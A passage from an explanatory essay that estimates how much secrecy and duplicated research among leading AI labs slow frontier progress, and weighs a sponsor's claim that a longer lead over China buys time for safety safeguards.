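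That estimate is crude. The catalogue gives DeepSeek extra weight, because Barnett drew half of it from DeepSeek's own model, and the leaders had probably already found some of DeepSeek's methods. But the catalogue also leaves out Moonshot, Alibaba and the rest, which pushes the estimate the other way. Even if the true loss were three times as large, it would be less than a month and a half per year.

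Secrecy among the leading labs could waste money, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all pay for experiments whose results one of the others may already have. If three labs each spent the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on exploration in 2024, and all found the same things, they would together spend $13.5 billion on discoveries that one lab could have made for $4.5 billion. If they shared their results, they could spend the other $9 billion looking for something new.

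Hardly anyone has tried to measure how much repeated research slows progress. The nearest thing to an estimate is Aschenbrenner's 10%, but he chose that figure for the sake of argument, and it refers to friction from security measures, not to repeated research. If it applied only to research on methods, a year's progress at the frontier would take about 12.5 months. If repeated research halved the improvement in methods on a logarithmic scale, from threefold a year to 1.7-fold, a year's progress would take 15 months. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the same halving would stretch it to 17 months, because methods would account for more of the progress.

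The loss may be smaller. The leading labs hire one another's staff, see one another's products and read the papers that Chinese labs publish. They would duplicate some work anyway, because labs often pursue the same idea at the same time. Secrecy can also encourage research, since a lab has more reason to fund the search for a method if it expects to have that method to itself for six months.

Measured AI progress sped up around April 2024, a year after OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4, so secrecy caused no obvious slowdown. But spending on compute rose enormously over the same period and could have hidden a real loss from secrecy. Nobody can observe how fast the labs would have moved if they had kept publishing.

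George Whitesides, a Democratic sponsor of the October bill, wants a longer lead for the sake of safety. He said that every month of keeping China from stealing American progress "is a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". A longer lead gives the leading labs time to build safeguards but does not make them use it that way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with one another, and delaying a lab in Beijing does not reduce the pressure on each of them to release its next model before the other two.
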